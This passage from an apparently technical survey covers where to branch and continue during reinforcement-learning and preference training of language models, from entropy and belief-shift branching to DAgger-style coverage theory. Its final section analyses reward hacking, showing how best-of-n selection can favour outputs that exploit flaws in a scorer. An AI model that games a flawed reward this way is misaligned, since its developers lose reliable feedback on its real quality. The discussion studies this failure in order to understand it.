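Yu and colleagues then trained two small models with DATPO, their sentence-level branching method. The models averaged 22.4% and 31.3% accuracy per answer on five maths benchmarks, compared with 21.7% and 30.3% with TreeRL. The gap was wider in the share of problems solved at least once in several attempts, which was 54.9% and 60.4% with DATPO and 46.1% and 56.7% with TreeRL. TreeRL also trailed GRPO on that measure, where GRPO scored 48.2% and 58.3%, so the wider exploration seen in sampling did not carry over to the trained models. DATPO also adds more branches on harder problems and rewards siblings for being different, so its lead can't be attributed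 to the branch points alone.

### Branching at steps that later text attends to

Liu and colleagues score each step of a solution using attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text as it writes. For every attention unit in the model, they add up how strongly the text at least four steps later attends to that step. The highest total is the step's score. In high-scoring steps, the model is often making a plan or checking its work.

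Liu and colleagues tested whether these steps matter by blocking the model's attention to one step at a time on AIME competition problems. Accuracy fell most when the blocked step was in the top fifth by attention score, and less when it was in the top fifth by entropy.

The training program takes the top fifth of steps by attention score and branches at the two earliest. Branching there instead of at uncertain tokens, as TreeRL does, raised the average over six benchmarks from 55.1% to 56.3%. This compares the two placement rules fairly directly in training, but the change also moves the branches earlier and from tokens to whole steps. Liu and colleagues found that blocking attention to early steps did more damage than blocking it to late ones, so some of the gain may come from branching early. A training run that branched at early steps with low attention scores would have separated the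 effect of position from that of attention score.

### Wording and outcome

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) raises the more basic objection that entropy measures freedom of wording, which may have nothing to do with the outcome. In the water tank problem, the model might begin its second line with "The pump removes", "In 8 minutes" or "Next". If all three are equally likely, the entropy is high, but each leads to the same 120 litres, so branching there would give three paraphrases of one solution.

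The paper also objects that entropy is near zero for a confidently written step, even a wrong one. This point is weaker. If the model takes a step with probability $q$, the value before the step is an average over that step and the alternatives:

$$V_{\text{before}} = q\,V_{\text{after}} + (1-q)\,V_{\text{other}}$$

It follows that

$$V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}} = (1-q)\,(V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{other}})$$

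so the step can't change the value by more than $1-q$. If the model makes the same mistake 95% of the time, the outcome was nearly settled before it wrote the mistake, and new endings from there would mostly repeat it. A turning point therefore requires uncertainty about what to do next, though uncertainty about wording is no sign of a turning point.

The proposed alternative, belief-shift branching, tracks the answer that the model expects to reach. At up to 16 line breaks in a finished solution, the program adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and records the model's probabilities for the first token of the answer. It compares the probabilities $p$ and $q$ from neighbouring line breaks using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

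$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{h(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{h(v)}, \qquad h = \frac{p+q}{2}$$

The sum runs over possible tokens $v$. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and at most $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the model first gives two answers equal probability and then gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.10. The program branches just before the step with the largest shift, so the new endings replace that step. Another version measures how strongly each of the model's internal layers already points to the solution's final answer. The probes add about 1% to the computation of a training step for maths and less than 5% for code.

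This signal can also give false alarms. A model may be almost certain to complete a calculation correctly but unable to give the result before doing the work. If it is asked for the answer too early, it guesses, so the expected answer shifts sharply one line later, even though the chance of success was high throughout.

To check how well the signals find real turning points, the paper estimated the value at up to 128 positions per solution, using 16 rollouts at each. It then picked ten positions with each rule and measured how closely straight lines between them matched the full value curve. A belief-shift signal came first in all eight combinations of four models and two benchmarks, though sometimes narrowly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the belief-shift signals had average errors of about 5.94 to 5.99, compared with 6.04 for the best other rule. In one example solution,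 ten branches chosen by belief shift captured 3.6 times as much change in value as ten chosen by entropy, because six of the entropy branches were at points where the model was already certain to succeed.

### Belief shifts in training

The paper then trained three models on maths and on code, changing only the rule for choosing branch points. For each problem, every arm sampled four solutions and added two new endings to each, for 12 answers in all. The table gives average accuracy (%) over three maths benchmarks or three levels of coding difficulty.

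| Model and task | Midpoint | Entropy | Belief shift, asked | Belief shift, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, maths | 19.5 | 20.7 | 23.3 | 22.2 |
| Nemotron-9B, maths | 40.9 | 40.0 | 45.1 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 28.6 | 28.7 | 28.7 | 29.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B, code | 31.0 | 29.0 | 34.9 | 31.5 |
| Nemotron-9B, code | 64.5 | 62.9 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 31.8 | 31.7 | 32.2 | 31.4 |

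A belief-shift rule had the highest average in five of the six rows. The entropy rule had a lower average than the midpoint rule in four. Clustering can't explain the entropy rule's lower averages, because each solution had only one branch point and the rule averaged surprisal over whole segments, much as Yu and colleagues average entropy over sentences. The result fits the objection that entropy reflects wording.

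The gains are uneven, and on Qwen3-4B the best belief-shift rule beat the best simple one by less than a point. The paper attributes this to how similar the endings were. After training, siblings reached the same final answer 63% of the time, compared with about 5% for the original model. Even a well-placed branch reveals little when the model writes nearly the same ending each time, so placement may matter less as training makes a model more consistent.

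Every arm's accuracy is also somewhat inflated, because it comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks. Other settings can matter more than the branch point. Replacing the training update with standard GRPO lowered OLMo's maths average from 23.3% to 15.2%. Reading four tokens of the expected answer instead of one raised the average to 26.8%, perhaps because different numbers often begin with the same token.

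### Branching where a choice could go either way

A program can also look for states where the model is likely to make a different choice if it tries again. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ReMAP*, do this for a model that answers questions about images and may look up stored visual details as it reasons. At each state, the model either requests one of two kinds of stored detail or carries on writing. If it made its actual choice with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $m$ new continuations chooses differently is

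$$1 - p^m$$

With two continuations, this is 75% for an even choice and 19% for a choice made with 90% probability.

Jiang and colleagues compared four rules for placing branch points on 192 prompts without changing the model. They recorded how often continuations from a branch made different requests, and how much the final rewards varied when they did. A measure combining the two was 0.144 for their rule, 0.143 for the entropy of the choice, 0.084 for random placement and 0.067 for a rule based on changes in token entropy.

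The rule beats random placement only because its requests differed more often, 75.9% of the time compared with 38.5%. Dividing the combined measure by these rates gives the average variation in reward when requests differed, which is 0.19 for the rule and 0.22 for random placement. The rule is good at finding places where the model might choose differently, but those choices affected the reward no more than the ones random placement found. The measure also favours the rule by design, since it counts only branches with different requests. Measuring the entropy of one meaningful choice worked almost as well, which suggests that entropy is more useful when it doesn't include wording.

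### Dividing continuations among solutions

The rules so far choose where to branch within a solution. *TreePO* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to choose which of several unfinished solutions should split into more branches. Its tree grows in segments of fixed length, and by default every unfinished solution gets an equal share of the new branches. One variant gave more branches to solutions whose latest segment the model had given a high probability, and another gave more to those whose latest segment had a low probability. Every unfinished solution kept at least one branch.

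Both versions did worse than equal shares. Favouring unlikely segments gave the lowest accuracy on both benchmarks, along with longer answers and the highest entropy. Favouring likely segments did better but produced the least variety. Li and colleagues plot these results without giving final numbers, so the size of the drop in accuracy is unclear. The test shows that more variety can come with less learning, but it doesn't show where to branch in a finished solution.

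TRACE makes a similar allocation using estimated value. It trains agents that work in turns, each made up of a thought, an action such as a web search, and the result. A small model predicts the chance of success after every turn. TRACE then adds continuations where they are most likely to reverse the outcome of the original attempt. If an attempt failed, the probability that at least one of $k$ new continuations succeeds from a state with value $V$ is

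$$1 - (1-V)^k$$

If the attempt succeeded, the probability that at least one of $k$ new continuations fails is $1 - V^k$. At a value of 0.8, two new continuations have a 96% chance of including a success after a failed attempt, but only a 36% chance of including a failure after a successful one. TRACE therefore returns to high-value states in failed attempts and low-value states in successful ones, whereas a search for the best answer would favour high-value states in both.

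TRACE also sets how many first attempts each problem gets. Zou and colleagues tested the two choices separately on questions that require several facts, using an 8-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the percentage of problems whose attempts included both successes and failures.

| First attempts | Continuations | Accuracy (%) | Mixed outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 49.5 | 42.8 |
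| Chosen | Uniform | 49.8 | 49.1 |
| Uniform | Chosen | 50.0 | 47.3 |
| Chosen | Chosen | 50.6 | 52.3 |

Choosing where to continue raised accuracy by half a point on its own and by 0.8 points when TRACE also chose the first attempts. On maths problems, TRACE raised the share of mixed outcomes from 26.8% to 60.6% compared with GRPO, but accuracy rose only from 70.0% to 71.1%. Siblings must disagree to provide a learning signal, but more disagreement brings only a modest improvement.

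### Weighting the branches

Extra endings can distort the training target as well as the mix of prefixes. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions contain a hesitant passage and succeed half the time, while the other 70% succeed 90% of the time, for an overall success rate of 78%. If the program adds two endings to every hesitant solution, hesitant solutions make up 56% of the data, and the success rate in the data falls to 67.5%. An update that counts every answer equally will then give hesitant passages more weight than their frequency justifies.

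Weights can correct this. If each of the three endings counts for one third, the branched solution counts once in total and the average returns to 78%. In a tree with several levels, the weight of an answer is the product of these fractions along its path:

$$w = \prod_{j} \frac{1}{b_j}$$

where $b_j$ is the number of endings at the $j$th branch point. The program can then explore some prefixes more closely while still training towards the model's ordinary average reward. The extra endings make the estimates at those prefixes less noisy without giving the prefixes more influence.

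TreeRL partly corrects for the extra weight that branching creates. An opening shared by three solutions appears three times in the training data, so TreeRL divides its reward by √3, which reduces its total weight from 3 to about 1.7. Without this division, average accuracy fell by 1.9 points. Each ending counts in full, so branched prefixes still have extra influence.

Even the full correction is exact only if the decision to branch does not depend on what happened after the branch point. Suppose the model succeeds half the time from some state, and the program adds two endings from that state only when the first one fails. The failed ending and the two new ones then have an average success rate of one third. Even with the correct weights, the estimated success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 67%, instead of 50%.

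TRACE uses the final outcome in this way, and the other signals use later text less directly. Surprisal depends on the token just after the branch point, attention scores depend on later steps, and belief shifts depend on the step that the new endings replace. Averaging only the new endings avoids the bias in a branch point's value, because they are fresh samples regardless of why the position was chosen. But with two new endings per branch, this discards a third of the results.

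## Which states receive feedback: coverage and mismatch with later use

The three continuation rules collect feedback at different states. Random continuation collects it at states the current model reaches, and greedy continuation at states a better model would reach. Value-guided search spreads it across a tree, including states the search has barely visited.

Theory supports each choice under different conditions. Feedback at the model's own states teaches it to recover from mistakes, which matters when the mistakes are hard to avoid but can be repaired. Feedback at a better policy's states matters more when the model can learn to avoid the mistakes, or when it rarely reaches useful states on its own. Collecting some whole chains at random and others greedily covers both sets of states, but nobody appears to have tested this for step-level preference training.

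### How far greedy selection moves the states

Take all the next steps a model might sample from one state and rank them by score. Let $F(q)$ be the share of samples that score below $q$. An ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of $k$ samples scores below $q$ only if all $k$ do, which has probability $F(q)^k$. Differentiating gives the density of the step that greedy continuation takes:

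$$p_{\text{greedy}}(s' \mid s) = k\,F(q)^{k-1}\,\pi(s' \mid s)$$

where $q$ is the score of $s'$. With four candidates, the loop continues from a step in the bottom tenth once in 10,000 moves, as with the arithmetic slip earlier.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence puts the whole shift into one number. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, taken over the steps that the greedy rule chooses. With $u = F(q)$,

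$$\int_0^1 k u^{k-1} \ln\left(k u^{k-1}\right) du = \ln k - \frac{k-1}{k}$$

For $k = 4$ this is about 0.64 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The formula doesn't depend on the state, so the divergence between whole chains grows by the same amount at every step. The last column below uses fifteen steps, roughly the number at which SPO's scorer could distinguish candidates.

| Candidates | Chance of a bottom-tenth step | Chance of a top-tenth step | Divergence per step | Over fifteen steps |
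|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as random) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 0.00000001 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 18.1 |

At a divergence of 9.5 nats, a typical greedy chain is about 14,000 times as likely under greedy collection as under ordinary generation. A run of SPO's size, with 4,000 prompts, ten passes and fifteen scored steps, makes 600,000 moves. Random continuation would move into the bottom tenth about 60,000 times, and greedy continuation about 60 times.

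These figures assume continuous scores. Ties, which are common when a score is the number of successes in eight rollouts, make the shift smaller. With images, the shift in states can also be smaller than the shift in chains. A noisy image doesn't include the steps that led to it, so some effects of earlier selection may disappear. This doesn't happen with text, because a text prefix contains every earlier step.

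### The case for the learner's own states

The classic argument for collecting feedback in the states the learner visits comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do at each state the policy visited, adds the answers to a growing dataset and retrains on all of it.

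Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert at a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training states. If those states come from the expert's own runs, the learner's expected extra cost can be as high as $T^2\epsilon$, because one early mistake may take it somewhere it has never trained. If they come from the learner's runs, the bound is

$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

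where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards. With 20 steps, a 1% error rate and $u = 1$, the bounds are 4 and 0.2.

The comparison is a little generous to DAgger, since a learner may find it harder to reach a 1% error rate on its own messier states. DAgger's advantage also disappears if even the expert can't undo a mistake, because $u$ can then be as large as $T$. The dead-prefix argument for greedy continuation concerns this same situation.

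*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang et al., 2015) separates two choices that DAgger combines. The *roll-in* policy determines which states the learner trains on. The *roll-out* policy completes the task from each possible next step to estimate the loss that step leads to. Either policy can be the learned policy or a reference policy, which serves as the expert. The policy for a roll-out can also be picked at random from the two.

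| Roll-in | Reference roll-out | Mixed roll-out | Learned roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Can hide large errors | Can hide large errors | Can hide large errors |
| Learned | Can miss a simple improvement if the reference is poor | Good | As hard as reinforcement learning |

Their counterexample against reference roll-in has two decisions. At the start, action $a$ leads to state $s_2$ and action $b$ to state $s_3$. The reference takes $a$ and finishes without loss. It could finish without loss from $s_3$ too, by choosing $f$ instead of $e$, but it never visits $s_3$, so the learner gets no feedback on that choice. If the reference also does the roll-outs, $b$ looks as good as $a$, because the reference would follow it with $f$. The learner can therefore adopt $b$ and get a perfect training score, but it then has to guess between $e$ and $f$ whenever it runs.

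Roll-outs by the learner itself would show that $b$ is risky. Chang and colleagues therefore give a second version in which the learner's features cannot distinguish $a$ from $b$, so the learner takes $b$ half the time whatever the feedback. It is still never trained at $s_3$.

### How closely greedy continuation resembles the counterexample

A greedy loop also trains on better states than the model will reach in later use. It scores the rejected candidates, so the model learns to avoid them, but it almost never collects feedback on how to continue after a rejected candidate.

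Greedy continuation only partly resembles this counterexample. The counterexample needs a state that the roll-in policy never reaches, whereas greedy continuation selects from the model's own samples and still makes a mistake whenever all of them do. With four candidates, a mistake that the model makes 80% of the time is still selected 41% of the time, so common mistakes stay in the data while rarer ones nearly disappear.

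Training also moves the model towards steps that the scorer rates highly. If training works well, the model becomes more likely to reach the states that greedy continuation visited. The mismatch is worst when feedback is collected only once, selection is strong, and the model changes little.

The roll-out policy matters too. If a much stronger model completes the rollouts, it may recover from a bad step and hide the danger, as in the first version of the counterexample. If the model completes its own rollouts, only the second version applies, and greedy continuation does harm only if the model can't learn to avoid the step.

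Chang and colleagues tested all the combinations on dependency parsing, which means finding the grammatical links between words. Each cell gives the percentage of words the parser linked correctly, first with reference roll-in and then with learned roll-in.

| Reference policy | Reference roll-out | Mixed roll-out | Learned roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.2 → 90.7 | 89.7 → 90.5 | 88.2 → 86.9 |
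| Suboptimal | 83.3 → 87.1 | 87.2 → 90.2 | 81.6 → 86.8 |
| Bad | 68.7 → 75.8 | 65.4 → 89.4 | 66.7 → 87.5 |

Their results are less uniform than their conclusion that reference roll-in is always bad. The top right cell is the closest match to a greedy loop with an accurate scorer and the model's own rollouts, and there reference roll-in did better than learned roll-in by 1.3 points. On a classification task, learned roll-in did better in the same comparison, with an average cost of 0.266 against 0.279. In part-of-speech tagging, the choice of roll-in made almost no difference. The large gains came from avoiding the states of a poor reference, which is a different problem from avoiding states that are too good.

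### Why good states are often enough

Later work weakened the theoretical case for DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied plain imitation of recorded expert runs. They trained the learner with the logarithmic loss, which rewards it for giving the expert's actions high probability. If the learner is able to represent the expert, the same parameters serve every step, and the expert is deterministic, the shortfall in reward is of order

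$$\frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $R$ is the range of the total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner could choose from, and $n$ the number of expert runs. For a maths problem whose only reward is a correct final answer, $R$ is 1, and the bound doesn't grow with the length of the solution. They also proved that querying the expert at the learner's own states cannot improve on this in general without further assumptions about the policies.

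The guarantee's key condition is that the learner can represent the expert, and the second version of the counterexample violates it. A large language model imitating something like its own best-of-four selections may come close to meeting this condition. But step-level preference training only raises one candidate's probability relative to another's, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply. Foster and colleagues also note that learning from states the learner itself reaches probably helps in practice, for reasons the existing theory is too coarse to capture.

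Some experiments with text support the same conclusion. In *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation*, Welleck, Brantley and colleagues (2019) trained networks to write sentences in a learned order. In preliminary runs, training on the states of an oracle that had access to the target sentence gave the best results, contrary to the theory. They suggest that this is because a learner's early states are noisy and a high-capacity model gains little from training on its own states. A language model that can already write coherent solutions has less of this early noise, which weakens the case for training it on oracle states.

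### One shortfall, counted at two sets of states

A standard identity explains why both sides can be right. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of it, and Chang and colleagues use it in both directions. Let $\eta(\pi)$ be a policy's expected reward, $d_\pi^t$ its distribution of states at step $t$, and $Q^\pi(s,\pi')$ the expected reward from state $s$ if $\pi'$ takes the next step and $\pi$ takes the rest. The model $\pi$ then falls short of a better policy $\pi^*$ by

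$$\eta(\pi^*)-\eta(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}^t}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi^*)-Q^{\pi}(s,\pi)\right]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}^t}\left[Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*)-Q^{\pi^*}(s,\pi)\right]$$

In the middle expression, the states come from the better policy and the model finishes from there. In the last expression, the roles are swapped.

Suppose solutions have two steps and the model gets the first one right 70% of the time. It then finishes correctly 90% of the time after a right first step and 20% of the time after a wrong one. A perfect policy could still finish correctly after 80% of wrong first steps. The model succeeds 69% of the time overall, 31 points below a perfect score of 100%.

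Counting at the states the better policy visits attributes 21 of those 31 points to the first step, because a right first step raises the model's chance of success from 69% to 90%, and the other 10 to the second step. Counting at the states the model itself visits attributes only 6 points to the first step, because a perfect policy could repair most of the damage from a wrong one. Of the rest, 7 points come from failures after a right first step and 18 from failures to recover from a wrong one.

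Learning to avoid the wrong first step would raise the model's success rate to 90%, and requires feedback at the start of the solution. If the model keeps making the mistake but learns to recover perfectly, its success rate would rise to 87%, but this requires feedback after the mistake. Greedy continuation with four candidates and a perfect scorer would follow a wrong first step less than 1% of the time, so it can teach the model to avoid the mistake but hardly ever how to recover from it.

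The identity also implies that the choice of states should depend on the source of the scores. Scores from the model's own rollouts measure the shortfall exactly when collected at a better policy's states, while scores from a near-perfect completer do so at the model's states. Neither guarantee applies to random continuation scored with the model's own rollouts. It finds improvements at the states the model visits now, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and can miss improvements at other states.

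### Restarting in better places

Kakade and Langford were concerned with such missed improvements. One of their examples is a row of 50 states in which two actions move left and one moves right, with the goal at the right end. A policy that picks actions at random needs on the order of $10^{15}$ moves to reach the goal, so feedback at the states it visits contains almost no information about the goal. In another example, learning at one state reduces the share of time the policy spends at a second state from 20% to about one in ten million.

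Their remedy is a *restart distribution*, which lets the algorithm begin from states of the designer's choosing. For a task of $T$ steps, the guarantee takes the form

$$\eta(\pi^*)-\eta(\pi)\;\le\; T\,\epsilon\,\max_s \frac{d_{\pi^*}(s)}{d(s)}$$

Here $d$ is the distribution of states at which the algorithm collects feedback, and $\epsilon$ is the average improvement still available in those states from changing a single action. (Kakade and Langford discount later rewards, and a factor based on the discount replaces $T$.) The ratio is large when a good policy often visits states that the feedback rarely covers. Kakade and Langford recommend a fairly uniform restart distribution or, where prior knowledge allows, one based on the states an optimal policy tends to visit.

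*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls this kind of maximum ratio the distribution mismatch coefficient. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the coefficient is asymmetric and is finite only if the collected states include every state that the target policy visits.

Random continuation is the safer rule when the target is unclear. With four candidates, greedy selection is at most four times as likely as random continuation to take a particular step. The reverse ratio has no upper limit; it is 250,000 for a step at the first percentile and keeps rising for worse steps. But the factor of four compounds, and over fifteen steps it can reach $4^{15}$, about a billion, so random continuation may still leave the best long chains almost uncovered.

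*Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis, 2008) discusses methods that use rollouts to find the best action at a set of states, then train a classifier to choose those actions. It describes earlier evidence that results improved when the training states came from the improved policy, which takes the best action each time. Greedy continuation visits very similar states. One explanation was that the classifier will later act as the improved policy, so it will encounter those states.

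That explanation holds only if training reproduces the improvement gained by choosing the best actions. A classifier trained on those actions may follow the improved policy closely, but a language model may still make most of its old mistakes after one round of preference training. Greedy continuation would then have collected feedback on states that the model often fails to reach.

### What theories of preference data add

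*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies coverage in DPO directly, though for whole responses. It analyses a loop that repeatedly samples pairs of responses from the current model, labels them, and updates the model. Its coverage number $C$ measures how poorly the starting model's responses reveal the differences that matter under the target policy. A large $C$ means that informative responses are rare.

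Each update moves the model towards the target, where its samples become more informative, so the next update has better data. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, training on the starting model's responses alone can require

$$\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$. The repeated loop needs the larger of

$$\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{and}\quad C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

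where $R$ limits how far the target lies from the starting model. With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about a million pairs against 39,000. However, the first batch must already contain at least about $C$ pairs. If the model almost never produces a useful response, on-policy sampling has the same trouble as the random policy on the row of 50 states.

The experiments support repeated sampling. Kim, Yun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on chat prompts and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Training on three rounds of fresh responses raised the rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, while three passes over off-policy data raised it to 41.3%. The model trained on off-policy data scored slightly higher on a few tests of general ability, including a science exam and a test of truthfulness.

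These results don't help much in choosing between random and greedy continuation, because both rules can sample fresh pools from the latest model and would gain from doing so. The theory applies to steps if we treat each state as a prompt and each candidate as a response. Its basic analysis assumes that training prompts come from the distribution on which the model will later work. Of the two rules, only random continuation meets this assumption for states.

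Kim, Yun and colleagues also propose a sampler that changes the prompts. Half of each batch comes from the usual prompts and the current model. The other half comes from a fixed design, computed in advance, that chooses prompts and responses to keep the largest remaining uncertainty small. In theory, this removes the dependence on $C$ and needs only two rounds. In effect, it adds a broad spread of states to the ordinary ones, much as Kakade and Langford suggest mixing a restart distribution with the natural starting states. The language-model experiments by Kim, Yun and colleagues test on-policy sampling, not this design, which requires a separate calculation for every prompt. There are too many possible prefixes to do this for each one without some way to group them.

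*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2025) studies which response pairs make DPO converge fastest. It measures error as the difference between the true reward gap of two responses and the gap implied by the model's probabilities. With exact gradients, sampling responses uniformly brings the error below $0.588^T$ after $T$ updates. Adding pairs in which one response is sampled to favour high reward and the other to favour low reward lowers this bound to $0.5^{2^T-1}$. After five updates, the bounds are about 0.07 and $5 \times 10^{-10}$.

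The gain comes from correcting the shape of the DPO loss, which responds more weakly to errors on pairs with a large reward gap $z$. The mixed sampler offsets this by drawing pairs in proportion to

$$2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$$

The correction is mild because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the sampler draws a pair with the largest possible gap only 1.27 times as often as a pair with no gap. Taking the best and worst of several samples selects much more strongly, though Shi and colleagues treat it as an approximation to the guided half of their mixture.

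In language-model tests, a practical version of the method won 80.7% of comparisons with the starting model on a safety dataset, against 78.3% for ordinary on-policy sampling. On a second dataset the figures were 84.4% and 83.5%, a difference within the variation between runs. The reward model that labelled the training pairs was also used to decide which responses won.

Faster convergence with guided pairs does not support greedy continuation, because the sampler determines what to compare, not which step to take next. However, Shi and colleagues bound the remaining loss in performance by the average error over pairs with one response from the optimal policy and one from the current model. By analogy, feedback matters most at states that either policy visits, which favours covering the states of both policies over choosing one policy.

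### Mixing the rules

At each step, a loop could continue from the best candidate half the time and from a random one otherwise. With four candidates, the chance of continuing from a step in the bottom tenth would be about 5%. Any single step would be at least half as likely as under ordinary generation, but over fifteen steps, some chains would be up to $2^{15}$, or about 33,000, times less likely.

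Tossing the coin once per chain is better. If half the chains are random throughout and half are greedy throughout, every ordinary chain and every greedy chain appears at no less than half its usual rate, whatever its length, so the mismatch coefficient is at most 2 for either target. However, each kind of chain gets only half the budget.

A third mixture would choose steps at random up to some point and greedily after that. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) tests a similar arrangement in distillation, where a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher. The student acts for a stretch, and then the teacher takes over and completes the task. In a preference loop, this mixture would collect feedback on good ways to recover from ordinary mistakes. But the loop has no teacher, so the greedy part can only follow recoveries that the model already produces in its pools.

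DAgger also suggests a schedule. Ross and colleagues let the expert choose some of the actions during collection, because early policies make many mistakes and visit states that won't matter later. The expert's average share over the rounds must approach zero. Here, that would mean starting with greedy continuation and ending with random. Starting greedily makes sense on problems where ordinary samples almost always fail, but when the model already solves a problem half the time, its ordinary states are informative from the start. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, with the expert in control for the first round only, often worked best, so there is little reason to prolong the greedy phase.

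Any schedule also has to replace its states as the model changes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that rating an old chain again updates its feedback but not its states. DAgger deliberately keeps old states, and there is some evidence that they remain useful. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) followed a fixed set of prefixes from a student's first responses. After 40 training steps on newer responses, 99.15% of these prefixes had become less likely. The average divergence between student and teacher on them had fallen from 0.774 to 0.448, so the student had improved on these prefixes without training on them, but the teacher could still correct it there.

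The 99.15% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because samples from one distribution are usually less probable under another, and any long prefix is unlikely to recur word for word. Coverage depends on whether the model still reaches similar situations, which the probability of an exact prefix doesn't measure.

### An experiment that would settle the point

The deciding test would be to train one language model on problems with checkable answers, changing only the continuation rule. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) treats the source of the prefixes and the training loss as separate choices in distillation, and the same separation would work here. In each round, the current model would produce one set of random chains, one set of greedy chains, and one set with an even mix of the two. The experimenters would then draw a fresh pool at every state in each set, keeping the pool size,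 scorer, pairing method and number of updates the same across sets.

The comparison needs two versions. One would give each arm the same number of usable pairs, to test how useful a pair is for training at each kind of state. The other would give each arm the same computation, so that the result also reflects greedy continuation wasting fewer rollouts on dead prefixes. If greedy continuation won only in the second version, that would mean it saves computation but doesn't find better states to learn from.

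The experimenters should also start the trained models from held-out prefixes, some correct so far and some containing a first error, because overall accuracy would not be enough to explain the result. If the coverage argument is right, models trained on greedy states should do worse after errors, and the gap should be largest where a stronger model can still recover. If they do no worse after errors, models don't need separate feedback on recovery, and the main objection to greedy states fails. Testing with and without step selection would show whether each continuation rule does best in the setting whose states resemble the ones it collects.

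A comparison would need several training runs per arm and a large test set. On 500 problems with accuracy near 50%, the standard error of one score is 2.2 points, which is larger than most of the differences reported so far for language models.

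## What happens when the scorer is wrong: bias and reward hacking

We mostly assumed accurate scores when discussing coverage, but real scorers make mistakes. The continuation rules also differ in how much the scores influence the choice of the next state. A greedy loop uses each score both to build the training pair and to choose the next state, while a random loop uses it only to build the pair.

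Most research on scorer errors concerns inference, where a system searches for a good answer without training a model. In that setting, following a flawed score can produce worse output than not selecting at all. The damage in data collection is less direct, because a loop that follows a bad step can still label the candidates after it correctly. The few relevant training experiments suggest that models tolerate random label errors fairly well but learn the wrong thing from systematic ones. Random continuation doesn't correct systematic errors.

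### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose four candidates are equally good, and the scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error to each. On average, the highest score will be too high by 1.03 standard deviations of the error. The excess is 0.56 with two candidates and 1.42 with eight. A randomly chosen candidate's score has no such bias, because its error averages zero.

Rollouts also overestimate the candidate that looks best. If four candidates each lead to the right answer half the time and the loop runs eight rollouts from each, the highest of the four measured success rates will average 68%.

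When the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. Let $\sigma_v$ be the standard deviation of true quality, $\sigma_e$ that of the error, and $m_k$ the average maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. If both are normally distributed, the winner's lead over the average candidate splits into

$$\text{real lead} = \frac{m_k\,\sigma_v^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}}, \qquad \text{overestimate} = \frac{m_k\,\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

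If the two spreads are equal, half of the apparent lead is real. The real lead also grows with $k$, so random error of this kind makes selection less useful but never harmful.

### Larger pools and exploitable flaws

Selection becomes harmful when some bad candidates reliably score well. Suppose one candidate in 100 exploits a flaw in the scorer, which ranks it top although it is worthless. The other candidates have qualities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the scorer ranks them correctly. The average quality of the winner is then

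$$0.99^k \times \frac{k}{k+1}$$

This rises from 0.50 with one candidate to 0.82 with ten, then falls to 0.46 with 75, because more than half of pools that large contain a worthless candidate.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-$n$ and similar methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It may only rise, only fall, rise then fall, or fall then rise. They recommend softening the selection with the softmax rule given earlier. Finding the right temperature requires some examples with known true rewards.

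In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed the pattern in simulated robots. A control model proposes several short sequences of actions, a simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted reward. The researchers added errors to the predictions, such as 10 cm of noise in object positions, then rescored the chosen actions with an accurate simulator.

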